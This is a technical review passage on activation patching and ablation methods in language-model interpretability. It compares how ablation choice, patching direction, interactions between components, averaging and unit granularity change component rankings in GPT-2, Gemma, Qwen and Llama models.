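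Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes in GPT-2 small: 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. They extracted circuits with gradient-based scores and compared them in pairs using the Jaccard index. The index's coefficient of variation peaked near an amplitude of 0.2, meaning that the overlap between circuits varied most from pair to pair, relative to its mean, around that level.

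One possible reason is a threshold between noise that the model can tolerate and noise that breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can still recover the right completion with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Near such a threshold, only some random draws might disrupt the task. Errors in the gradient estimates could also contribute to the spread. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis at several noise amplitudes to see whether a circuit appears at all of them or only within some range.

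### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's activity can do two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the current prompt that later layers need. Spoofing adds misleading information, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by giving later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want an importance score to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

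Their method replaces the component's output with a constant a*, chosen to minimise the average loss L between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the full model's prediction on prompt X, and M(X, a) is the prediction with the component's output fixed at a constant a. There is no formula for the best constant, so it is approximated by gradient descent, starting from the mean output.

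No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value. Since the optimal constant also contains no information about the prompt, Li and Janson conclude that any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

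The comparison of methods covered the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with random, distinct names.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
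|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, replacing zero with a better constant removes almost nine tenths of the ablation loss. If every component's loss had shrunk by the same factor, the ranking would not have changed. The correlation of 0.590 shows that zero ablation ranks components substantially differently from counterfactual ablation. This does not prove that the counterfactual ranking is right, and Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation may measure deletion better than their reference, counterfactual ablation.

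### Recent comparisons of zero and mean ablation

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1% of units most involved in each grammatical phenomenon it studied, once by replacing their activations with zeros and once with their means. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models with high correlations have mean activations very close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same, whereas GPT-2's means often differ clearly from zero. The choice of replacement may therefore matter more than usual in the GPT-2 family, which most patching studies have used.

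*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar results in Llama-3.1-8B. It disabled the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation reduced performance by 40.6 points and mean ablation by 36.3, with standard deviations of about 6 points across samples of problems. Both studies measured the damage from disabling a set of units they had already selected, so they do not show whether the two ablations would rank individual units in the same order.

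Other studies found larger differences. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, reports that zero ablation is harsher and gives more variable faithfulness. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that scored well when activity was replaced with activity from other prompts did much worse when it was replaced with zeros. The choice of replacement can therefore affect which ranking method appears best.

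*Thinking Sparks!* chose zero ablation because mean ablation did not distinguish between its groups of heads. In a pilot on competition mathematics, mean-ablating five "reasoning heads" lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from the base model. The study attributes this to how hard it is to find a suitable average when prompts vary widely in length and content. But two equally important groups would give the same result, so the pilot is weak evidence against mean ablation.

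### When wrong information does more harm than none

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared replacing component outputs with zeros and replacing them with activations from other prompts, using factual recall in GPT-2 small. They treated each layer's attention output and MLP output as separate components, 24 in total, and replaced them at the last token. Their score is the mean squared change in logit difference, divided by twice its variance over prompts.

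The first MLP block scored 0.181 when its activity was replaced with activity from another prompt and about 0.078 when it was replaced with zeros, so supplying wrong information did more damage than removing information. In one example, replacing the block's activity on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its activity on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from first to 95th among the predicted tokens. On IOI, replacing the same block's activity with zeros did more damage.

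The results also depend on what the two prompts have in common. When they shared neither subject nor relation, the first MLP block scored 0.214 and the attention output of layer 9 scored 0.067. When they shared the subject, the scores were 0.172 and 0.014, a ratio of about 12. When they shared the relation, for example when both were about citizenship, the MLP score fell to 0.081 and the attention score stayed close to 0.067, so the two were almost equal. The MLP block seems to carry mainly information about the relation, which would explain why its score falls when both prompts have the same one.

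Mean ablation of the MLP block had a larger effect than zero ablation here, with a score of 0.103 compared with about 0.078.

### Averaging over prompts

Prompts differ in how much the corruption changes the output, and researchers have to decide whether prompts with a large change should count for more. Suppose the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs is 1 on one prompt and 9 on another. Two components have the following effects:

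| | Prompt 1 (gap 1) | Prompt 2 (gap 9) | Mean effect | Mean share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | (0.50 + 0.10)/2 = 0.30 |
| Component B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.85 | (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25 |

B ranks first by mean effect, but A ranks first if the researcher normalises each prompt before averaging. Averaging first and normalising afterwards, as Gidi and colleagues did, always preserves the order of the raw means. Here it gives 0.70/5 = 0.14 for A and 1.85/5 = 0.37 for B.

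Normalising each prompt separately becomes unreliable when a gap is close to zero. If a third prompt had a gap of only 0.01, a random fluctuation of 0.05 would count as a share of 5 and dominate the average. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem with a metric that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had devised for arithmetic, which divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. A gain of 0.01 counts as 10 if the starting probability is 0.001, but as 0.1 if it is 0.1. With token swaps, the starting probability was usually tiny, and the metric produced an extremely sharp peak.

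The ranking also depends on how researchers treat signs when they average effects across prompts. A component with effects of +1 and −1 on two prompts has a signed mean of 0 and a mean absolute value of 1. A second component with an effect of 0.6 on both prompts ranks above the first by signed mean and below it by mean absolute value. Taking absolute values only after averaging, as Gidi and colleagues did, still gives the first component a score of 0.

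The signed mean can be near zero for a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation, but it can make a component with no systematic effect look important, because random fluctuations no longer cancel either. If such a component's scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, its mean absolute value approaches about 0.8σ, rather than zero, as the researcher adds prompts. Using the median instead of the mean can also change the circuit a researcher finds.

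Guo and colleagues report that the first MLP block ranks ninth of 24 under zero ablation but first when its activity is replaced with activity from other prompts. They conclude that deletion and replacement are not interchangeable. But their appendix, which uses mean squared changes, ranks the block first under zero and mean ablation too. The discrepancy may come from averaging, since squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. If the ninth place comes from signed means, it reflects the averaging method more than the use of zeros.

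### Errors or different questions

Some researchers treat disagreements between these methods as errors to remove. Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should be measured by how well the model could perform without it, and that only optimal ablation measures this correctly. On this view, the extra loss from replacing a component's output with zeros does not reflect its importance. Zhang and Nanda similarly advise against using noise as the corruption and probability as the output metric, because both can give misleading results.

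Other papers treat the methods as measuring different things. *Thinking Sparks!* describes zero and mean ablation as probing "different notions of importance". Pinier and colleagues use patching to select heads but zero ablation to measure how removing them affects accuracy, because patching restores one head in a corrupted run, while zero ablation removes many heads from a clean run.

Some disagreements are clearly errors. The negative score for L0H10 under noise contradicts what the head does on clean prompts. A metric that starts at a probability of 0.0005 can barely fall, so it can show almost no negative effect. Dividing by a gap close to zero is also a mistake for any purpose.

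In the IOI task, changing the third name reveals the S-inhibition heads, and changing the first two reveals the name movers. Both results are correct, but neither corruption alone identifies the complete set of heads for the task.

The right ablation depends on what the researcher wants to know. Optimal ablation is easier to justify for testing whether a component supplies information about the prompt. Zero ablation is more relevant to someone who plans to shrink the model by deleting the component, because deletion has the same effect as setting the component's output to zero. The right averaging method also depends on the question. Raw means are suitable for finding the components with the largest total effect on a dataset, while per-prompt shares are suitable for finding those that matter on a typical prompt, provided that every prompt has a clear gap to explain.

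## Patching direction and interactions between components

Suppose a toy model has three components, A, B and C. Its output is 1 if at least one of A and B has its clean activity, plus 0.4 if C does, so it outputs 1.4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising A or B alone has no effect, because the other still supplies the 1. Noising C alone lowers the output by 0.4. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt. Restoring A or B alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and restoring C alone raises it to 0.4.

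If the model instead outputs 1 only when A and B are both clean, noising either one reduces the output to 0. Denoising only one of them leaves the output at 0, because the other is still corrupted.

| Rule for the 1 | Noising scores (A, B, C) | Denoising scores (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | 0, 0, 0.4 | 1, 1, 0.4 |
| Both A and B must be clean | 1, 1, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.4 |

Under either rule, C ranks first in one patching direction and last in the other. Using more prompts would not make the two rankings agree, because these scores contain no error.

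Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two arrangements as an OR gate and an AND gate. They interpret a large noising effect as evidence that a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and a large denoising effect as evidence that the component is sufficient to restore it. Neither property implies the other. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that combines the two words. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, whose clean activity already contains the result of everything before it. Restoring the head alone fails because the neuron also requires "Peace" as input.

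### Using both directions to classify edges

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the same idea to edges and add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently, as C does in the toy example. They extract one circuit by noising and another of equal size by denoising. They classify edges that appear only in the noising circuit as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER.

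They tested these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that lead into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect. For ADDER edges, removing a second edge increased the damage considerably.

Redundancy also makes circuits less repeatable. A noising search that deletes edges one at a time can drop either of two redundant edges but must then keep the other, so the result depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues extracted IOI circuits of 1,000 edges with 30 random seeds. Using both noising and denoising, instead of noising alone, reduced the number of edges that differed between seeds by about 22 with ACDC and by about 90 with a method that learns which edges to keep.

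The labels depend on the cutoff. An ADDER edge that is narrowly included in the noising circuit and narrowly excluded from the denoising circuit is labeled an AND edge. The proportions of the three types also varied with the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of each, while the method that learns which edges to keep found many more ADDER edges. The proportions are therefore weak evidence of how common each type is in GPT-2 small.

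### The noising effect as denoising plus interaction

Real components are rarely perfect gates, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the difference between the two directions as a quantity. Write Y(x, m) for the output metric when the model runs on prompt x while one component has its activity from prompt m. There are four possible runs:

| Run | Prompt | Component's activity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
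| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y(clean, clean) |
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | Y(clean, corr) |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | Y(corr, clean) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(corr, corr) |

The two effects are

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corr)

denoising effect = Y(corr, clean) − Y(corr, corr),

and the interaction is the first minus the second:

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corr) − Y(corr, clean) + Y(corr, corr).

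Therefore

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

In the toy example, the interaction for component A is (1.4 − 1.4) − (1 − 0) = −1 when either A or B is enough, and (1.4 − 0.4) − (0 − 0) = 1 when both are required. The interaction for C is zero in both cases.

The equation is true by definition and does not explain where the interaction comes from. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component, and the other heads in the same layer add their own outputs to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call all of this the component's bypass. Patching changes the component's output but not the bypass, and later layers read the sum of the two. If those layers' response to the component's output depends on what the bypass contains, the two patching directions give different scores.

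Papers use the term "natural indirect effect" for different patching directions. Judea Pearl introduced it in 2001 for the effect of changing a component while everything outside it stays in its baseline state. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, this is denoising. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* follows VanderWeele and uses "natural indirect effect" for noising, so readers need to check which of the four runs a paper subtracts.

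### What determines the size of the interaction

Let z be the value of the residual stream just after the component has written to it, and Ψ(z) the output metric that the rest of the model computes from z. From the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the component's output changes by δ_M and its bypass by δ_B. The stream's values in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram: z′ (corrupted), z′ + δ_M (denoising), z′ + δ_B (noising) and z′ + δ_M + δ_B (clean).

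Denoising measures how much Ψ changes along one δ_M side of the parallelogram, and noising measures the change along the opposite side. The two changes are equal if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M stays the same as the bypass moves by δ_B. Second derivatives measure how this slope changes, and integrating them over the parallelogram gives

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ (its Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram. The size of the interaction therefore has an upper bound:

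|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

The last factor is the maximum curvature of Ψ over the parallelogram. The formula requires Ψ to be twice differentiable, which holds for the usual building blocks of current language models.

The interaction is exactly zero under either of two conditions, even if Ψ is not differentiable:

- The component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, so δ_M = 0 or δ_B = 0.
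- The effects of the component and the bypass simply add throughout the parallelogram, as they do when Ψ is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

If both changes are half as large and the curvature is similar, the bound falls to a quarter, while the component's ordinary effect falls only to about half. The two rankings should therefore agree more when the prompts are more similar. The output metric also matters because Ψ includes it. For example, probability is a nonlinear function of the logits, so using it as the metric can create an interaction between two components whose effects on the logit difference add.

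When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activity of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction between the heads grew roughly in proportion to how far the activity had moved. They also measured interactions in 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into model weights. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on such models because they already know the correct circuit. In 99 of these models, no interaction reached 0.00001, because each operation reads only its own variables from separate parts of the stream. A method can therefore do well on these models without being able to handle interactions.

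### How far the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by exact patching in each direction. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the two rankings ranged from almost 1 to about 0.5:

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation between noising and denoising |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
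| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, start year ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Larger models gave lower values on the last two tasks. The value was 0.10 for Greater-than in GPT-2 XL and 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. The two IOI rows support this, since they differ only in the corruption. Similarity is harder to judge for the other tasks. The greater-than corruption changes only two digits, yet its correlation is about as low as that of IOI with three new names. The bound depends on distances between activations and on curvature, and a researcher cannot determine either from the text of the prompts.

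For IOI with unrelated names, the individual scores show large changes at the top of the ranking. A correlation near 0.5 is not enough to show this, because rho gives swaps at the bottom of the list the same weight as swaps at the top, so the value could come mostly from reshuffling among unimportant heads.

### What each direction misses in the IOI circuit

These scores come from 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a sentence that uses the same template with three new names. Ranks run from 1, for the head that helps most, to 144.

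| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 0.309 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 5 | 15 |
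| L10H1 | Backup | 0.257 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 6 | 21 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

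L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, but a negative interaction of nearly the same size reduces its noising effect to 0.294. L9H6 falls further, from 2nd in the denoising ranking to 142nd in the noising ranking, because replacing its output on the clean prompt raises the logit difference by 0.473. Part of this fall is due to sorting by signed score, since L9H6 would be ninth in the noising ranking by absolute value. The four backup heads in the table, those that behave most like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th for denoising but between 15th and 128th for noising.

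The ranks of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads shift in the opposite direction. Noising places all nine between ranks 2 and 26, but their denoising effects lie between −0.142 and 0.020, so they contribute almost entirely through interaction. The corrupted sentence has no repeated name for these heads to detect. It also contains neither of the two names that the metric compares, so the name movers would have neither name to copy even if a restored head redirected them.

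The two directions can agree even when their rankings are incomplete. With swapped names, the interaction nearly disappears and the rankings almost match (correlation 0.919), but none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 under noising. One of them, L5H5, ranks second with unrelated names. A researcher who chose the corruption with the higher correlation would therefore miss these heads when noising.

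### Why single scores do not add up

Papers usually score heads one at a time and then remove or keep them in groups. For two components A and B,

joint noising effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction.

The cross-interaction is the change in either component's effect when the other is corrupted. If A and B are redundant, as in the first toy example, their separate effects are 0 and 0 and their joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is 1. If both are necessary, their separate effects are 1 and 1 and their joint effect is still 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. A larger set has one such term for every subset of two or more components, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million terms.

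In the experiment with unrelated names, the effects of noising each of the 26 heads separately add up to 5.66, but noising all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual sentences don't explain it.

The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so on balance they help. When the circuit is already noised, noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they are pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the first effect minus the second, −2.52, so a single score for the outside heads can't describe both cases.

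MLP blocks show redundancy as well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced early MLP outputs with their averages on the greater-than task and measured the difference in mean logits between the right and wrong years. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each block partly compensates for the loss of the other, so ranking them by their separate effects understates the importance of both.

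### Backup heads

The backup heads of the IOI circuit are the standard example of redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023 and, as cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, found that backups make up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Noising the original component then reveals about 30% of its effect, which is often enough to detect the component but may not be enough to rank it correctly.

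Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that zeroing the three name movers in GPT-2 small reduced an average logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Zeroing them together with the eight published backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any score computed from the intact model one component at a time, so collecting more prompts cannot solve this problem.

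Their method ablates each remaining head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation and 67% for the best score from the intact model. Scoring heads only after removing the name movers reached 77%, because heads that were already important also score highly. The method takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary ablation. It also requires the researcher to know the primary heads in advance. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the success rate fell to about 40%, somewhat worse than guessing.

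*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* raises doubts about some of the published backup heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised all three name movers, the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 changed by no more than 0.02, even though their negative interactions might suggest that they stand in for the name movers. Other backups changed more, with the effect of L10H2 rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and L11H2 going from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

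The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Gong and colleagues zeroed the heads and measured changes in the whole output distribution, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the heads' activity with activity from other sentences and measured only the logit difference. Whether a head counts as a backup may depend on these choices. The original IOI study chose its backup heads by first disabling the name movers, so a test against those labels favours similar methods.

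### Scoring sets of components together

An exhaustive search avoids all these problems but is feasible only for very small sets. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) evaluated all 1,024 combinations of active and mean-ablated heads for ten IOI heads. Depending on which of the other nine heads were active, the contribution of L9H6 ranged from −1.21 to 0.19 and that of L8H6 from 0.32 to 1.82. Testing all 26 circuit heads this way would require 67 million combinations, and testing all 144 heads about 2 × 10⁴³.

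Even a complete table of pairwise interactions can miss interactions among three or more components. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. If the third input is random, the other two do not help predict the output, so every pairwise interaction is zero on average even though the output depends on all three inputs. Aghilar and colleagues also found that the same pair of heads can reinforce each other in one context and replace each other in another, so they report redundancy and synergy separately instead of as one signed number.

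Greedy search needs far fewer runs. It starts with the best single component and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the set. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used it on Pythia-410M to find the heads that carry the effect of a symbol's count on the model's choice between two answers. They scored each set by combining how much zeroing its heads reduces this effect with how well patching them reproduces it in both directions. Choosing up to 12 heads from a shortlist of 48 requires scoring at most 510 sets.

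Greedy search scored higher than a ranking by single-head patching in four versions of the task, by between 0.015 and 0.17 on a combined score with a maximum of 2. The gain was smallest in the version where the set had only one head. Greedy search is guaranteed to find a near-optimal set only if adding a head never lowers the score and a further condition limits how strongly heads can reinforce one another. Li and colleagues note that their score does not meet these conditions, since adding a head sometimes lowered it.

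A faster alternative is to make membership continuous. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, give each component a weight between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace it fully), adjust all the weights together by gradient descent, and gradually push them towards 0 or 1. For attention heads in GPT-2 medium, on a set of sentences about gender bias, the results were:

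| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single scores | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 |
| Continuous weights | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

On another bias dataset in GPT-2 small, the set found with continuous weights had a Jaccard index of 0.64 with the greedy set and 0.44 with the set of highest single scores. In Llama-3.2-1B, adding heads in order of their single scores reduced the joint effect from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%. With 10% of the heads, however, the set chosen by single scores had a larger effect than the set chosen by continuous weights, which reached only 0.366. Yan and colleagues also select sets for the largest effect on the metric, which is not the same as finding the components that the intact model relies on most.

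In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) also learn which sets to patch, but produce a full ranking. Their algorithm starts with large sets to detect heads that matter only in combination, then moves to smaller ones to separate the members. It can also pin some later heads at their clean values to prevent them from compensating. For the IOI groups, ordinary noising gives the backups a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With pinning, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

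On Llama-3.1-8B, training the new method took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact noising of every head took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training took two to eight times as long as exact noising. Across three models and five tasks, one measure of how much performance falls when the top-ranked heads are removed averaged 0.65 for the new method and 0.64 for exact single-head noising with heads sorted by signed score. Sorting the same single-head scores by absolute value gave 0.56. On this measure, the choice between signed and absolute scores made a larger difference than joint scoring.

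### Whether to remove the interaction

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues against removing the interaction, though a researcher who wants one number for each component's own contribution might see it as contamination. Subtracting the interaction from a noising score leaves the denoising score, which ranks the name movers correctly but misses the heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. Any method guaranteed to control for all interactions would have to search through combinations of components, which is impossible in practice for a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose reporting the interaction as a separate finding, as epidemiologists do when, for example, the effect of alcohol on an infection depends on a person's age.

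The pinning results also count against routinely removing backup behaviour. In *Slaying the Hydra*, pinning every eligible later head lowered the study's three measures of circuit quality on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the selected heads more specific to the task but worsened the other two measures. One possible reason is that pinning blocks ordinary indirect effects along with backup behaviour. An induction head works by changing what later heads do, so holding those heads fixed removes much of its contribution.

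But a single head's interaction is not enough to identify its role. Duplicate-token heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, although the first group helps the model and the second hurts it. The two groups also differ in how they interact with S-inhibition heads, which only measurements on pairs reveal. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative cross-interaction, while all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have a positive one.

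The interaction is most useful for detecting when a component's rank depends on the state of the rest of the model. Computing it takes one more patched run per component and prompt, which roughly doubles the compute needed for patching in one direction. If the interaction is close to zero for the highest-ranked components, the choice of direction hardly matters for them on those prompts. If it is as large as it is for L9H9, noising better measures what the intact model would lose without the component, and denoising what the component can restore by itself.

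## Which components are ranked, and at what level of detail

Most published patching rankings list attention heads, but a researcher can also score whole layers, MLP blocks, single neurons, learned features or edges. The choice of unit can change the ranking even when every score is exact.

Suppose a model has two MLP blocks, X and Y, and the effects of their neurons add. Block X has two active neurons, with effects of +5 and −5. Block Y has ten, each with an effect of +0.4. In a list of blocks, Y comes first with a score of 4 and X comes last with 0. In a list of neurons sorted by absolute value, the two neurons of X come first. Both lists are correct, because replacing all of X leaves the output unchanged, while replacing either of its active neurons alone changes the output by 5.

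Something similar happens in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' IOI experiment with three unrelated names, four of the six highest-ranked heads for denoising are in this layer, and their effects add up to 1.868. Another head in the layer, L10H7, has an effect of −1.614, which reduces the sum to 0.254. Patching all five heads together may have a different effect from this sum, because later layers and the final normalisation are nonlinear, but a ranking of whole layers could easily place layer 10 well below its strongest heads.

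### How many units there are to rank

Ranking finer units produces a much longer list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts a total of 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B, but 239,616 neurons inside the MLP blocks.

| Unit | Number in Gemma-2-2B | What one score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 26 | All the heads and the MLP block of the layer |
| MLP block | 26 | The summed output of 9,216 neurons |
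| Attention head | 208 | Everything the head writes |
| Edge | More than 70,000 | What one component reads from one earlier component |
| MLP neuron | 239,616 | One neuron's contribution to its block |
| Learned feature | 425,984 in one published set | One direction in the residual stream |

A rule such as "keep the top 10%" therefore selects 24 components at one level and about 24,000 neurons at another.

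Learned features come from an auxiliary network, usually a sparse autoencoder, that reconstructs the model's activations from a few active directions at a time. A feature ranking leaves out whatever the network fails to reconstruct. In Li and Subramani's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, this remainder ranged from 6% of the variance at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. They held it fixed, so no feature's score includes it.

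### One token position or all of them

Each component produces an output at every token of the prompt, and a researcher can patch all of these outputs at once or only some. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, a study of how a model chooses a tool, such as a weather service or a translator. They used 16 pairs of equally long prompts that call for different tools. While running the model on one prompt, they replaced a layer's entire attention or MLP output with the one from the other prompt, and measured how much of the difference between the two tools' logits this accounted for.

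| Model | Patched output | At the tokens where the requests differ | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MLP, layer 0 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Attention, layer 23 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MLP, layer 33 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Attention, layer 0 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | MLP, layer 0 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Attention, layer 24 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

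In Gemma, the first MLP block matters only at the request tokens, and the attention output of layer 23 matters only at the last token. Patching only the last token would therefore put the first MLP block at the bottom of the ranking. The two values of 0.99 in Qwen are weak evidence about the importance of layer 0, because replacing its output at every differing token is almost the same as replacing the request itself.

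Gemma's last MLP block has a negative score because, on most prompts, it lowers the logit of whichever tool the model is about to name. Patching in its output from the other run instead reduces the other tool's logit, which is already lower, so the gap widens.

Scoring 144 heads separately at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 patched runs per pair of prompts, instead of 144. Positions must also correspond across prompts, as they do in templated prompts but usually not in ordinary text. Many studies therefore use one score for all positions. Li and Subramani, for example, sum each component's estimated effects over the tokens, so a component that helps at one token and hurts at another can get a score near zero.

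### Heads and MLP blocks in one list

Wu, Wang and colleagues also patched each individual attention head and MLP block, and averaged the change in the chosen tool's logit over ten pairs of tools.

| | Gemma 3 4B, heads | Gemma 3 4B, MLP blocks | Qwen 3 4B, heads | Qwen 3 4B, MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 272 | 34 | 1,152 | 36 |
| Sum of all effects | 73.3 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| Strongest one | 6.48 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
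| Sum of the strongest three | 12.6 | 4.7 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Sum of the strongest five | 16.1 | 6.8 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

Whether attention heads or MLP blocks appear more important depends on whether their effects are summed or averaged. Heads account for 80% of the summed effect in Gemma and 88% in Qwen, but an average MLP block has 1.94 times the effect of an average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen. The strongest heads have clearly larger effects than the strongest MLP blocks in Gemma, while in Qwen the two are about equal.

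Much of this comes from how the models divide their layers. Gemma 3 4B has eight heads per layer and Qwen 3 4B has 32, but both have one MLP block per layer. Splitting the same attention computation among more heads tends to lower each head's score, and therefore its position in a list that ranks heads and MLP blocks together, even though attention's total contribution is unchanged.

Wu, Wang and colleagues prefer to compare the strongest few components of each kind, because a sum grows with the number of heads. This reduces the effect of pool size but does not remove it. The strongest of 1,152 heads will tend to score higher than the strongest of 36 blocks even if the two kinds are alike, because it is the maximum of a much larger pool.

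A mixed list, which ranks attention heads and MLP blocks together, is the right one for finding which single replacement would change the output most. Separate lists are safer for finding which heads stand out among heads, because MLP blocks with generally strong effects can take up most of the places above the cutoff in a mixed list.

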